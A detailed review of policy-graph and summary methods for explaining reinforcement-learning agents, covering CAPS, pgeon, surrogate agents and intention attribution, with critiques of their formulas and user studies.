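Amitai and Amir tested their videos of disagreements on 74 people, who had to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They compared the videos with a standard method that summarises each agent separately by showing the moments when, by the agent's own estimate, its choice of action matters most. Two good agents may do the same thing at such moments. A single clip can also mislead viewers, some of whom thought that the best agent was indecisive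 because one clip showed it leaping between logs. For all three pairs of agents, significantly more people chose correctly with the videos of disagreements, although they were no more confident in their answers.

In a second study, 45 people watched cars on a motorway and judged which of two agents showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. The videos of disagreements did significantly better in one comparison, but mostly because the standard method happened to choose unrepresentative clips for that comparison.

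The evidence is less favourable when the task is to predict what an agent will do. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) had participants memorise a simple policy that a player called Alice used to move through a maze. The participants then used decision trees to predict another agent's moves. Some trees gave every action in full, while others showed "same as Alice" wherever the two policies agreed.

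The analysis excluded 36 people who failed the practice questions, leaving 51. They answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete one was smaller. Even when the tree that referred to Alice was much smaller, it had no significant advantage in speed, accuracy or perceived difficulty. Remembering Alice's policy may have taken as much effort as the smaller tree saved. Bewley and colleagues' graphs avoid this burden because each one gives all the transition probabilities for its window.

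Readers still have to compare the graphs. In a study by Boggess and colleagues, participants correctly answered more questions about how a team of robots coordinates when they used one combined summary than when they used a separate policy graph for each robot, placed side by side. This result may not apply to comparing stages of training, but it suggests that using the same nodes in every graph may not be enough to make comparison easy.

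## CAPS, a policy graph with nodes described in words: McCalmon, Liu and colleagues, 2022 and 2023

In 2022, McCalmon and colleagues presented Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries (CAPS), a method for drawing policy graphs that people with no background in reinforcement learning can read. Each node has a description in words, such as "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly", whereas APG Gen only lists the features that separate one node from another. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues added answers to "what if" questions in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (2023).

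Their main example is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley to a flag on the right-hand hill. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* documentation, the state consists of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. The car can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up momentum. The task is a good test of an explanation because most people would wrongly expect the car to accelerate right all the way.

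### A small sample of behaviour

CAPS starts from a record of fewer than 500 time steps. For each step, the record contains the state, the action, the next state, the agent's value estimate and the entropy of its action probabilities. Some agents, such as those trained with the DQN algorithm, have no action probabilities because they always take the action with the highest estimated value. CAPS instead records the difference in estimated value between their best and worst actions.

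CAPS takes few resources to use with a small sample, but the graph can include only situations that occurred in that sample. The 2022 graph for CartPole has no node for a fallen pole because the agent never dropped the pole in the recorded steps. CAPS would probably produce the same graph for an agent that drops the pole once in fifty attempts. In McCalmon and colleagues' published code, the example command for Mountain Car uses only three episodes.

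### Clusters from gaps in the data

CAPS groups the recorded states with CLTree, an algorithm by Bing Liu, Yiyuan Xia and Philip Yu that finds clusters with a decision tree. A decision tree needs labelled examples, but the recorded states have no labels. According to *Interpretable Clustering using Unsupervised Binary Trees* (2011), CLTree solves this by adding an equal number of artificial points, spread evenly over the whole space. The tree then learns to distinguish real points from artificial ones, which separates dense regions from nearly empty ones.

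Suppose a record contains 100 positions on a line from 0 to 10, half of them between 1 and 2 and half between 8 and 9. The program adds 100 artificial points, ten for each unit of length. Cuts at 2 and 8 isolate a middle stretch with 60 artificial points and no real ones. The two outer stretches, each with 50 real points and 20 artificial ones, become the clusters. Real data usually produces too many regions, so CLTree prunes the tree and merges some of them, according to *FIND IT*, a paper about another clustering algorithm.

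A gap in the data doesn't necessarily mark a change in behaviour. The car leaves more records per unit of distance where it moves slowly, so a region may be dense only because the car is slow there. The courier's states would be even harder to cluster, because the cells of a grid are evenly spaced. McCalmon and colleagues acknowledge that nearby states may call for different actions or have different values. They add the agent's action and value estimate to the data that CLTree clusters, so that two states with the same position but different actions are some distance apart.

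The tree doesn't have to separate states by action, however, so a node can contain states with different actions. CAPS therefore writes each action and its probability on the edges. This also lets it summarise agents that choose actions at random, which APG Gen can't do. Otherwise, it counts transitions between groups as Topin and Veloso's method does.

The tree also lets the reader choose the size of the graph. Stopping at a height of four gives a small graph, and going down to five splits some of its nodes in two. A developer can start with the small graph and look at the larger one only where a node seems to combine several kinds of behaviour.

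### Choosing how many nodes

For users who don't want to choose a height themselves, the program picks the one with the lowest score:

score = (1/n) Σ (V(c) − V̂(c))² + (1/n) Σ H(c) + αn

Here n is the number of nodes at that height, and the sums run over the nodes. V(c) is the average value estimate of the states in node c, and V̂(c) is the value the graph implies for it. H(c) is the entropy of the actions in the node, and α is the penalty per node. The first term should be small when the graph's transition probabilities are accurate, and the second should be small when most nodes have one clear action. The third term keeps the graph small enough to read.

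The implied value comes from the nodes that can follow:

V̂(c) = γ Σ P(c, c′) V(c′)

This resembles the Bellman equation, but both papers print it without the reward. The omission matters in tasks with a reward at every step. The table compares two graphs of the courier's ten-step delivery run. One is the three-node graph with Fetch, Cross and Climb, and the other is a useless graph that puts all unfinished states in one node.

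| | One node | Three nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 1.72 | 0.24 |
| Value error, formula as printed | 0.27 | 2.21 |
| Total before the size penalty | 1.99 | 2.45 |
| Value error with the reward added | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Total before the size penalty | 1.95 | 0.83 |

With the printed formula, the useless single-node graph scores better than the three-node graph even without the size penalty. With the reward added, the three-node graph scores better as long as α is below about 0.56. The single-node graph has the smaller value error in both versions because averaging over the whole run hides most of the inconsistencies, so only its action entropy counts against it.

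The published experiments didn't run into this problem. Liu and colleagues plotted the terms against the number of nodes, and both the value error and the action entropy fell as the graph grew. They chose the size beyond which these reductions no longer outweighed the penalty for adding nodes. But the balance between the terms depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the value error by a hundred and leaves the entropy unchanged, so an α that works for one task may be far too small or too large for another.

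### Turning clusters into sentences

The user supplies the vocabulary. For Mountain Car, it consists of ten predicates. Five describe the position, such as "At the bottom" and "On the right slope", and five describe the movement, such as "Not moving" and "Moving left quickly". No two predicates in the same group can be true at once.

The program evaluates every predicate on every state in a node and keeps the predicates that are true in more than a set share of those states. It joins two predicates from the same group with "or". It joins two predicates from different groups with "and" if their correlation within the node exceeds a second threshold, and with "or" otherwise.

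The first threshold is the main difference from Hayes and Shah's system. McCalmon and colleagues' version of that system includes a predicate in a description only if it is true of every state in the group. Suppose a CartPole node contains 20 states. The pole is standing up in 19 of them and falling in one. The cart is moving left in 11 and right in 9, and it is on the left in 8 and in the middle in 12. No predicate is true in all 20 states, so the strict rule gives no description. A threshold of 30% keeps every predicate except falling. The remaining five form a description that McCalmon and colleagues report for a real node, in which the pole is standing up and the cart is moving either left or right and is "either on the left or in the middle".

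The strict rule gave no explanation for that node. For another, it gave only "Cart is moving left", while CAPS also described the pole and the cart's position. The strict rule gets worse as the data grows, because a single exception removes a predicate. However, Hayes and Shah's original method can also join alternatives with "or", so it might have described the first node with a longer formula.

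The new rule is also much faster than Quine-McCluskey because its running time grows with the number of pairs of predicates instead of exponentially. CAPS applies the predicates after the clustering, so a poor vocabulary makes the labels worse but doesn't change the graph or its fidelity. To use the published code on a new task, a programmer has to write a new class of predicates and a function that runs the agent and collects the data.

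A readable label lets someone who knows the task check the agent's choices. In the graph for blackjack, one node covers hands worth up to 16, and the agent always takes another card there. Standard strategy is to stop at 13 to 16 when the dealer shows a card from 2 to 6. If the label is accurate, an experienced player could see that the agent goes bust more often than it should.

### What the word "or" hides

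The CartPole sentence allows four combinations of movement and position, but the node might contain only two of them, with the cart moving right when it is on the left and moving left when it is in the middle. The cart would then keep returning to the same place, which is more useful to know than anything in the sentence. The sentence also doesn't show whether the cart moves left in half of the states or in nearly all of them.

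The labels can also overlap. Another node's label in the same table describes a cart in the middle and moving right, with a pole that is either standing up or "stabilizing to the right". When the cart is in the middle and moving right with the pole standing up, both labels fit, so a person can't tell from the words which node the situation belongs to.

Node labels omit rare conditions. In the courier's Climb node, "at the door" is true in one of the five recorded states, so a threshold of 30% removes it. The label becomes "has the parcel and is in the door's column", and the edges show that the robot goes up 80% of the time and puts the parcel down 20% of the time. The reader cannot tell that the robot puts the parcel down only at the door, although the user supplied a predicate for that condition. Lowering the threshold to 10% would include it, but would also add other uncommon conditions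 to every label.

The correlation rule doesn't work for a predicate that is true in every state of a node. Such a predicate doesn't vary, so its correlation with any other predicate is zero divided by zero, even though these are the predicates that most clearly belong in an "and". The rule also can't produce the CartPole sentence above. If the cart is always moving either left or right, any correlation between "standing up" and "moving left" is matched by an opposite one between "standing up" and "moving right", so at most one of the two pairs could qualify for an "and". The published labels seem more likely to come from a simpler rule that puts "or" inside each group and "and" between groups.

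### Critical states

CAPS outlines some nodes in red to mark them as critical, meaning that it is important to take a particular action there. For an agent with action probabilities, the program averages their entropy over the states in the node:

κ(c) = (1/|c|) Σ H(π(· | s))

It then marks the lowest 10% of nodes, on the assumption that an agent concentrates its probability on one action when the others would lead to bad results.

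Low entropy shows that the agent is consistent, not that the choice is important. The red traffic light, for example, has high entropy and so would not count as critical, even though going up there earns a penalty. The measure for agents without probabilities would do better here, because it compares the best action with the worst. An agent that has confidently learned the wrong action would also get a red outline for its mistake. This can be useful to a developer, but a lay reader could easily mistake the outline for a sign of good judgement.

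A critical node can also have unclear edges. If the agent is certain to go left in half of the node's states and certain to go right in the other half, the average entropy is zero. The node gets a red outline, but its edges show a 50% chance of each action, so the reader can't tell which action is important in which states.

In Mountain Car, the agent alternates between its three actions at the bottom of the valley, seemingly at random. High on the left slope it almost always coasts, and the graph marks this as critical. But a single push probably makes less difference there than at the bottom. A push adds energy in proportion to the car's speed, and the car is fast at the bottom and usually slow near the top of the slope, because it is about to roll back.

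The marking is also relative, so every graph gets some critical nodes, even if no single action matters much in the task. Liu and colleagues call the choice of 10% arbitrary.

### Forcing a different action

The 2023 version also labels each node with the expected number of steps until the task ends and the probability that the agent fails. For example, when the car is high on the left slope and moving left slowly, it coasts 100% of the time, needs another 47 steps on average and has a 0% chance of failing.

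CAPS uses these numbers to answer "what if" questions. A user picks a critical node and an action the agent would not normally take. The program forces the agent to take that action, lets it follow its usual policy afterwards, and reports the new number of steps and probability of failure. If accelerating would mean the car needs 60 steps instead of 47, the user has a reason why it coasts.

Hayes and Shah's answers to "Why didn't you …?" depend on logged examples of the expected action. CAPS describes the consequences of taking that action, so it can still answer when the action never appears in the log. For example, the badly trained courier steps left and right at the door. Forcing it to put the parcel down would finish the delivery in one step, which would show that its usual behaviour is wrong.

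Forcing a single action often doesn't answer the user's question. In the standard version of Mountain Car, one push changes the car's velocity by 0.001, and its top speed is 0.07, so the steps and the probability of failure would hardly change. A lay person asking "What if it accelerated right?" probably wants to know why the car doesn't drive straight up the hill. To answer that, the program would have to force the action at every step.

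The "what if" answers also need far more than 500 time steps. To estimate the probability of failure, Liu and colleagues train a separate neural network, with two layers of 64 neurons, on about 100,000 samples of the agent's behaviour. The method also requires putting the agent in a chosen state and making it do something unwise, which is easy in a simulator but might damage a real robot.

The probability of failure is harder to interpret when the outcome depends partly on luck. Even a perfect blackjack player often loses, so every node in the blackjack graph has a failure probability above zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is unclear in this case. Comparing the failure probabilities of the forced action and the usual action would help more than either number alone.

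### Fidelity on five tasks

Both papers tested fidelity on five tasks, including Mountain Car, blackjack and Cliffworld. The other two were CartPole and LunarLander in the 2022 paper, and a taxi task and another grid, Gridworld, in the 2023 paper. For each task, the researchers ran the agent for about 2,000 time steps, counted how often the graph gave the same action as the agent, and averaged the results over ten graphs. They did the same with Topin and Veloso's graphs and with graphs made by Zahavy and colleagues' method.

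CAPS was comparable to or better than the other two on every task except Cliffworld, where the APG did better. The agent in Cliffworld has to cross a grid without falling off a cliff along the bottom edge. It goes up one cell, right along the cliff, and down to the goal. Liu and colleagues say the APG did better because it tries to memorise pairs of states and actions, which works when the agent rarely varies its route. In the usual 4 × 12 version of the grid, the route takes 13 actions, so 2,000 time steps would cover it more than 150 times. A graph can do well on such a test by storing one short path, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do after the agent left that path.

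The results were similar for agents trained with DQN and with PPO, an algorithm that produces action probabilities. This supports the claim that the method doesn't depend on how the agent learned. Scores are limited, though, for policies that sample their actions from probabilities. If an agent picks among three actions with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, always predicting the most likely one is right only 40% of the time, even if the graph describes the policy perfectly.

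Another problem is that CAPS uses the agent's action when it clusters the data. If the fidelity test placed new states in nodes by the same coordinates, the action that the graph was supposed to predict would have helped to choose the node, making the scores too high. A strict test would choose the node from the state alone, because a person using the graph to predict the agent's action doesn't yet know that action.

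### A test with 163 crowd workers

The first user study tested whether lay people could read the graph. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw one frame from a Mountain Car episode and a graph. They picked the node that matched the frame, learned the correct answer, and then picked the action that the agent would probably take next. A control group answered only the question about the action, without a graph.

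The text of the 2022 paper gives the number of workers as 120, but the groups in its results table add up to 163, the number given in the 2023 paper.

| | Workers | Node correct | Action correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's APG | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' graph | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

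The differences are large and statistically significant. However, the abstracts of both papers give different figures, saying that people interpreted the policy accurately 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% with the next best method. A breakdown in McCalmon and colleagues' paper shows that these figures cover only the 20 slowest workers in each group, or 16 people out of 20 and 2 out of 20. Among all workers, CAPS beat the next best graph by a factor of about four and a half, compared with eight among the slowest 20.

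Leaving out people who rushed can be reasonable, but McCalmon, Liu and colleagues don't mention it in their abstracts, and how fast people answer may depend on the graph. They also state that workers who took longer gave better answers, except with the APG, but the breakdown doesn't fit this well. With Zahavy's graph, the share who got both answers right was lower among the slowest 20 than among all workers. With the APG, 40% of the slowest 20 picked the right action, compared with 28% of all workers.

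Only one of the 33 people in the control group answered correctly. If the question offered the agent's three actions, blind guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, and the chance of doing this badly by guessing would be below one in 10,000. The workers must have shared a wrong expectation, probably that the car would accelerate towards the flag. The researchers picked the three frames by hand, and the low score suggests that the agent did something unexpected in them. The study therefore shows that a graph can correct a false intuition. With frames chosen at random, the control group might have done much better, and the benefit of the graph would have looked smaller.

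A more important limitation is that the two rival graphs had no verbal labels. Zahavy's nodes had pictures, while the APG's had neither labels nor pictures. Without a description, a worker who sees a car on the left slope has almost no way to find the matching node, however good the clustering is. On the second question, only 28% of workers using the APG picked the right action, even though they already knew the correct node and every APG node has a single action. This suggests a problem with how the graph presented its information rather than with how it grouped the states.

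The labelling procedure works on any group of states, so the researchers could have labelled the APG's nodes too. They could also have removed the labels from the CAPS graph. Either comparison would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the clusters. Without one, the study is good evidence that lay people can use a labelled graph, but weak evidence for CLTree's clusters.

It also tested only one skill, finding a place on a diagram and reading the action next to it. Of the 36 workers who found the right CAPS node, 32 then gave the right action. Nobody had to follow the agent over several steps or spot a fault, though those tasks are the main reasons to graph a whole policy. Liu and colleagues point out that still frames also don't show speed, and they suggest using short videos instead.

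### Confidence before and after

The second study examined the "what if" answers. Liu and colleagues invited 50 students from Wake Forest University, most of whom knew little or nothing about reinforcement learning. The students read about a task and rated their confidence from 0 to 3. They then saw the CAPS graph and answered three questions about it: how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was to fail, and what it would do in a given node. They could then ask up to three "what if" questions before rating their confidence again.

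| | Gridworld | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the results | 51 | 44 |
| Confidence rose | 29.4% | 47.7% |
| Confidence stayed the same | 51.0% | 34.1% |
| Confidence fell | 19.6% | 18.2% |

Neither column supports the abstract's claim that confidence rose for 68.2% of users. That figure equals 30 of the 44 people in Mountain Car, but confidence rose for only 21 of them. The other nine were probably people who gave the highest rating both times. The discussion of Gridworld uses similar reasoning. It concludes that the explanations failed to improve confidence for only 8%, because 22 of the 26 people with unchanged ratings were already at the top of the scale. This leaves out the ten people whose confidence fell.

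Liu and colleagues also conclude that the tool is more effective for harder tasks, since confidence rose more often in Mountain Car than in Gridworld. The difference comes from how many people started at the highest confidence level and couldn't go up, which was 31 of 51 in Gridworld and 16 of 44 in Mountain Car. Among the rest, confidence rose for 15 of 20 in Gridworld and 21 of 28 in Mountain Car, which is 75% in both cases.

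Even these increases are hard to interpret. The first rating was about understanding the environment, and the last was about understanding the agent's behaviour. On a scale with only four levels, low ratings also tend to rise and high ones to fall when people answer a second time. No group saw the graph without the "what if" answers, so the increases could equally be due to the graph or to spending more time on the task.

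Participants answered the three questions before asking any "what if" questions, so their answers show only that they could read the graph. In Mountain Car, 79.5% gave the right number of steps, and 97.7% answered each of the other two questions correctly. In Gridworld, only 60.8% got the number of steps right. Liu and colleagues suspect that many people counted squares in the picture instead of looking at the graph.

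Lower confidence can also be more accurate. In Gridworld, the people whose confidence fell had answered the question about steps correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 80% for those whose confidence rose. Some of the people whose confidence fell may have realised that they had misunderstood the task.

### Robots with continuous actions

CAPS labels the edges of its graph with actions, so it needs a short list of them. A robot that can steer at any angle has no such list, and dividing the angles into ranges discards information. Liu and colleagues call this an open problem. Boggess and colleagues point out that CAPS also assumes a single policy, so it doesn't directly apply to a team of robots that each follow their own.

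In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, tried CAPS on continuous actions. They trained agents to steer around obstacles to a goal. They added estimates of future reward and future risk to each node of the CAPS graph, and labelled actions as serving either the task or safety. The graph predicted 63.4% of the actions of an undisturbed agent, but only 32% to 34% for three agents with different safety methods. These scores are low for a summary meant to help people judge whether an agent is safe.

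The researchers added the estimates because they found that CAPS alone didn't give users enough insight into why the agent chose an action. They asked 270 participants what an agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents with no protection against an attacker, participants answered 60.4% of the questions correctly with either CAPS or the extended graph. For protected agents, they answered 73.7% correctly with CAPS and 77.4% with the extended graph.

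The results table gives CAPS 40.2% on one of the protected agents, compared with 78.9% for the extended graph. The 40.2% figure is probably a misprint, because the reported average of 73.7% implies a score of about 67.8% for that agent.

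## Policy graphs that attribute intentions: the Barcelona group, 2021 to the present

A policy graph can look sensible and still describe its agent badly, so since 2021 a group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya has tested its graphs by using them to control an agent in place of the original policy. The group writes the predicates for its nodes by hand, whereas CAPS forms its nodes by clustering. The group's later work adds hypotheses about the agent's goals, so that explanations can cover what an action is for as well as when the agent takes it.

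### A surrogate that balances the pole

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, started from Hayes and Shah's CartPole example and its ten predicates. They trained 105 neural networks for different lengths of time, recorded 2,000 runs of each and built a graph from each network's runs. They turned each graph into a surrogate agent. At every step, the surrogate evaluates the predicates on the current state, finds the matching node and takes the action that the original network took most often there. If no node matches, it uses a similar one.

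With the ten original predicates, the surrogates often dropped the pole or ran off the track. Climent and colleagues concluded that the predicates could not describe a pole that leans to one side but stays there because the cart is moving. They added two predicates for a pole "stuck" to the left or right, which solved the problem. They point out that people who only read the explanations might not have noticed that anything was missing.

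| Who picks each action | Runs that last all 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Original network | 78.65% |
| Surrogate | 78.16% |
| Original or surrogate, at random | 72.95% |
| Original or a random action, at random | 5.54% |
| Random actions only | 0% |

The third row tests whether the two policies are compatible. Replacing half of the network's actions with actions from the surrogate lowers performance by about six percentage points, while replacing them with random actions makes almost every run fail.

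Under the printed definitions, a leaning pole is "falling" if it rotates further down and "stabilizing" if it rotates back up. That leaves "stuck" only for a rotation speed of exactly zero, which should hardly ever occur with continuous measurements. The program behind these results presumably used a different definition.

The surrogate can also succeed as often as the original while behaving differently. Across runs with the same starting conditions, the correlation between how far the original and the surrogate moved the cart was only 0.26. For networks with 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the surrogates succeeded more than 80% of the time and the originals less often. Climent and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph generalises well. But if the graph is meant to explain the agent, a surrogate that does better than the agent is also a mismatch. They conclude that the graph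 describes the agent's general strategy but may not explain what it does in a particular run.

### Two cooks in one kitchen

The group then moved to Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each cook can move in four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Overcooked-AI is a harder test for a policy graph because the right action can depend on the other cook.

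At a 2023 workshop, Alvarez-Napagao, Tormos and colleagues demonstrated graphs for one and for several agents, and an unfinished software library, in *Policy graphs in action*. Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024) presented the library as pgeon in *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour*. pgeon builds a graph from a simulator or a file of recorded steps, draws it, generates answers to the kinds of questions Hayes and Shah introduced, and creates surrogates. A greedy surrogate always takes the most frequent action in its current node, while a stochastic one samples an action using the recorded probabilities.

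This choice matters at the Climb node in the courier's first graph, where the probabilities are 80% for going up and 20% for putting the parcel down. A greedy surrogate always goes up there, so it reaches the door and then pushes against the edge of the grid forever. A stochastic surrogate wastes some steps trying to put the parcel down too early, but it delivers. Its average total reward is −14.4, compared with −9.5 for the original agent. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use this kind of reward gap to measure how much of the behaviour a graph has lost. Adding the predicate "at the door" eliminates the courier's gap.

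For Overcooked-AI, they built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. The simplest graphs describe what the cook is holding, the state of the pots, and which action would bring the cook closer to each item. Richer graphs add what the partner is holding, where the partner is, or both. In the kitchen called Simple, the cooks easily get in each other's way. In Random 0, a counter separates them, and one has to pass onions and dishes to the other, who can reach the pots and the serving counter. The table gives the average reward of the pair, first with the original cook and then with its surrogate. "Human-like" means the partner learned by imitating people, and "co-trained" means the two cooks learned together.

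| Cook whose actions count | Simple, human-like partner | Simple, co-trained partner | Random 0, human-like partner | Random 0, co-trained partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 251.3 | 387.9 | 108.0 | 395.0 |
| Surrogate, no partner predicates | 190.3 | 368.5 | 0.0 | 375.3 |
| Surrogate, what the partner holds | 216.6 | 372.4 | 0.0 | 379.2 |
| Surrogate, where the partner is | 226.0 | 380.1 | 108.6 | 383.2 |
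| Surrogate, both | 243.9 | 384.0 | 116.6 | 375.3 |

This report calculates the surrogates' rewards by adding the published gaps to the original rewards. The paper's formula subtracts the surrogate's reward from the original's, but its results make sense only if the subtraction is reversed. Under the formula as published, the poorest graph in Random 0 would have earned exactly twice the original reward.

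With the human-like partner in Random 0, the surrogate earns no reward unless its graph includes the partner's position. Including what the partner holds makes no difference. Explanations from a graph without the position would therefore omit something essential. With the co-trained partner, the same kitchen also requires cooperation. But the surrogate loses only about 5% without any partner predicates, so whether a graph needs to describe the partner depends on the partner as well as the kitchen.

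The small differences in the co-trained columns may not mean much, because the researchers seem to have rounded the gaps. Each is a whole percentage of the original reward, from 1% to 5%. A gap near zero also doesn't prove that a graph is informative. For a cook that acted at random, all the gaps were below one point, because a surrogate that acts at random scores just as badly.

### When entropy prefers the worse graph

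Running a surrogate requires access to the environment. Entropy needs only the graph, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues split it as in the courier example:

H(s) = Hₐ(s) + H_w(s)

Hₐ(s) = −Σ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s)

H_w(s) = −Σ P(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ P(s′ | s, a)

The action entropy Hₐ is the uncertainty about the action, and the world entropy H_w is the uncertainty about the next node once the action is known. For the cook with the human-like partner in Simple, adding both partner predicates lowered the action entropy from 1.46 to 1.31 bits but raised the world entropy from 0.52 to 0.90 bits. Total entropy therefore rose, although the surrogate became much better.

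Action entropy can also rank two graphs in the wrong order. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues show this with the traffic-light agent, which should go up on green but never on red. The light is yellow about 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent always goes left on yellow and up on green, and on red it picks at random among the three directions other than up. One graph combines yellow and red in a single node and gives green its own, while the other combines yellow and green and gives red its own.

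| | Green has its own node | Red has its own node |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy in the paper | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Action entropy from the probabilities above | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a surrogate goes up on green | 100% | 9% |

A surrogate based on the graph with a green node collects every reward and never incurs a penalty. One based on the graph with a red node misses ten rewards out of eleven, yet this graph has the lower entropy. Its entropy is lower because it separates red, where the agent's choice is random but harmless, from the other lights. Merging green with yellow adds little entropy because green is rare. The paper's entropy figures don't match its example probabilities. In particular, 0.71 is the entropy of a graph with three separate nodes, and merging nodes can't reduce action entropy below that. The graph with the red node has the lower entropy in both the paper's figures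 and a recalculation from the probabilities, so the argument holds.

Liu and colleagues average the entropy over nodes without weighting each node by how often it occurs, which gives rare situations more influence. But averaging over actions cannot reveal that going up on green is what matters, so somebody has to supply that information.

### Desires as hypotheses

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the user supply this information as a desire, which is a hypothesis that the agent takes a given action in a given set of states. For example, the desire to serve soup pairs the action "interact" with the states in which the cook holds soup and faces the serving counter. The term is not a claim about the agent's internal workings. The user guesses what the agent might be trying to do and tests the guess with two numbers from the graph: how often the agent is in one of those states, and how often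 it then takes the action.

A user might register putting the parcel down at the door as a desire of the badly trained courier robot that steps left and right there. Once at the door, the robot spends about half its time in the required state but puts the parcel down 0% of the time, so the desire fails the test.

These numbers cover only the last moment before success, and most of the time an agent is somewhere else. To cover earlier states, the method calculates an intention. The intention to fulfil desire d from state s is the probability that the agent will reach one of the desire's states and take the action there:

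I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(desired action | last state of the path)

The sum runs over all paths through the graph from s to one of those states. Suppose a cook who faces the serving counter with soup serves it 90% of the time. At the node before that, the chance of moving to the counter is 60%, so the intention there is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

The user also sets a commitment threshold, which is the lowest probability that counts as an intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the cook in this example counts as intending to serve soup, but with 0.6 it does not. A higher threshold makes the attributed intentions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

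### Working backwards

The program calculates intentions backwards, starting at the serving counter with 0.9. It multiplies this value by the probability of each transition that leads there and passes the result to the node before it. Those nodes pass values back in the same way. If the cook steps back from the counter in the 10% of cases where it doesn't serve, it gets another chance, which adds 0.54 × 0.06, or about 0.03. Another round adds 0.002. The program drops any contribution at or below a limit, usually 0.0001, and ends with an intention of 0.574. It never passes values back through the transition that fulfils the desire, because this would count repeated deliveries and could give a result above 1.

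The limit does much more than handle endless loops, which is the purpose Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give for it. Suppose a cook is seven steps from the counter, with four equally likely transitions at every step, and all routes lead to the counter. Success is certain, but each of the 16,384 routes has a probability of about 0.00006, so the program drops them all and gives the cook an intention of zero.

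Something similar seems to have happened in the experiments. In Simple, the co-trained cook that serves the soup does so repeatedly in every episode, so from almost any state it will eventually serve another. By the definition, its intention to serve should be close to 1 nearly all the time, but the paper reports that it has an intention only about 15% of the time and explains this by the cook being idle. The computed value is therefore better understood as the chance that the agent will fulfil the desire soon, by one of a few likely routes. This is close to the researchers' informal description of intentions, but it makes the limit a second threshold, which users should know about. It also means that adding predicates can lower an intention without any change in behaviour, because the same behaviour is then split among more paths, each less likely.

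### What, How and Why

Hayes and Shah's answers list the conditions under which a robot acts, but people tend to explain deliberate actions by giving their reasons. Someone who puts a pot of water on the stove will say that they want to cook pasta, not that the stove was free. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Bertram Malle, according to which about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour give the person's reasons. Their method therefore answers three new questions.

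The answer to "What do you intend to do in this state?" lists every desire whose intention reaches the threshold. In the paper's example, a cook in Simple holds a dish and stands at a pot of finished soup. The answer is that the cook intends to serve soup, with an intention value of 0.82.

The program answers "How do you plan to do it?" with a sequence of steps. From each node, it moves to the possible next node with the highest intention until it reaches a state where the agent can fulfil the desire. The cook's plan is to interact with the pot, go right, go down and interact with the serving counter. For each step, the answer lists the predicates that change, such as from holding a dish to holding soup.

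This plan is optimistic because the program doesn't account for how likely each step is. The program also has no rule for breaking ties. The courier always delivers in the end, so every node in its graph has an intention of 1, and the program could choose "go right and remain in Cross" forever. A second version of the algorithm avoids both problems by sampling paths according to the recorded probabilities. It counts a path as a failure if the intention drops below the threshold at any point along it.

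"Why would you take this action?" compares the expected intention after the action with the intention before it:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × I(s′) − I(s)

If the difference is positive, the action furthers the desire. Otherwise, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, so the program also calculates the chance that the intention will rise. For the cook at the pot, interacting serves the desire to deliver soup, with a 99% chance of an expected increase of 0.01.

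Scooping up the soup increases the intention by only 0.01, even though the cook can't deliver anything without doing so. The increase is small because the intention before the action already accounts for what the agent usually does. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, the average intention after the action equals the intention before it, so the difference is zero. A necessary step therefore gets less credit the more reliably the agent takes it. Comparing the action with the alternatives would be more informative, if the agent has tried them.

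*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, gives a different value for what looks like the same situation. The graph now includes the partner's position, and the cook at the pot starts with an intention of only 0.505. The value of 0.82 applies after the cook has scooped up the soup. The researchers traced the low value to the partner, who is close to the dishes and may be about to fetch one. If both cooks hold dishes, the human-like partner stops cooking, so in 49.5% of cases the cook leaves the serving to the partner. This is useful for understanding how the two work together, but it also shows how much an answer can depend on the predicates and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the cook would not count as intending to serve.

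### How much behaviour the intentions cover

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues summarise a whole graph with two numbers. They measure interpretability as the share of time that the agent spends in states with at least one attributed intention, and reliability as the average probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the method attributes it. They registered three kinds of desire: putting an onion in an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot that already has some, and serving soup.

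With a threshold of 0.5, the co-trained cook on the side of Random 0 with the pots had the best result. It had an intention 77% of the time, with a 91% chance of fulfilling it. In Simple, the cooks that specialised in serving were far less interpretable. They had an intention only 15% of the time, although their intentions were also very likely to be fulfilled.

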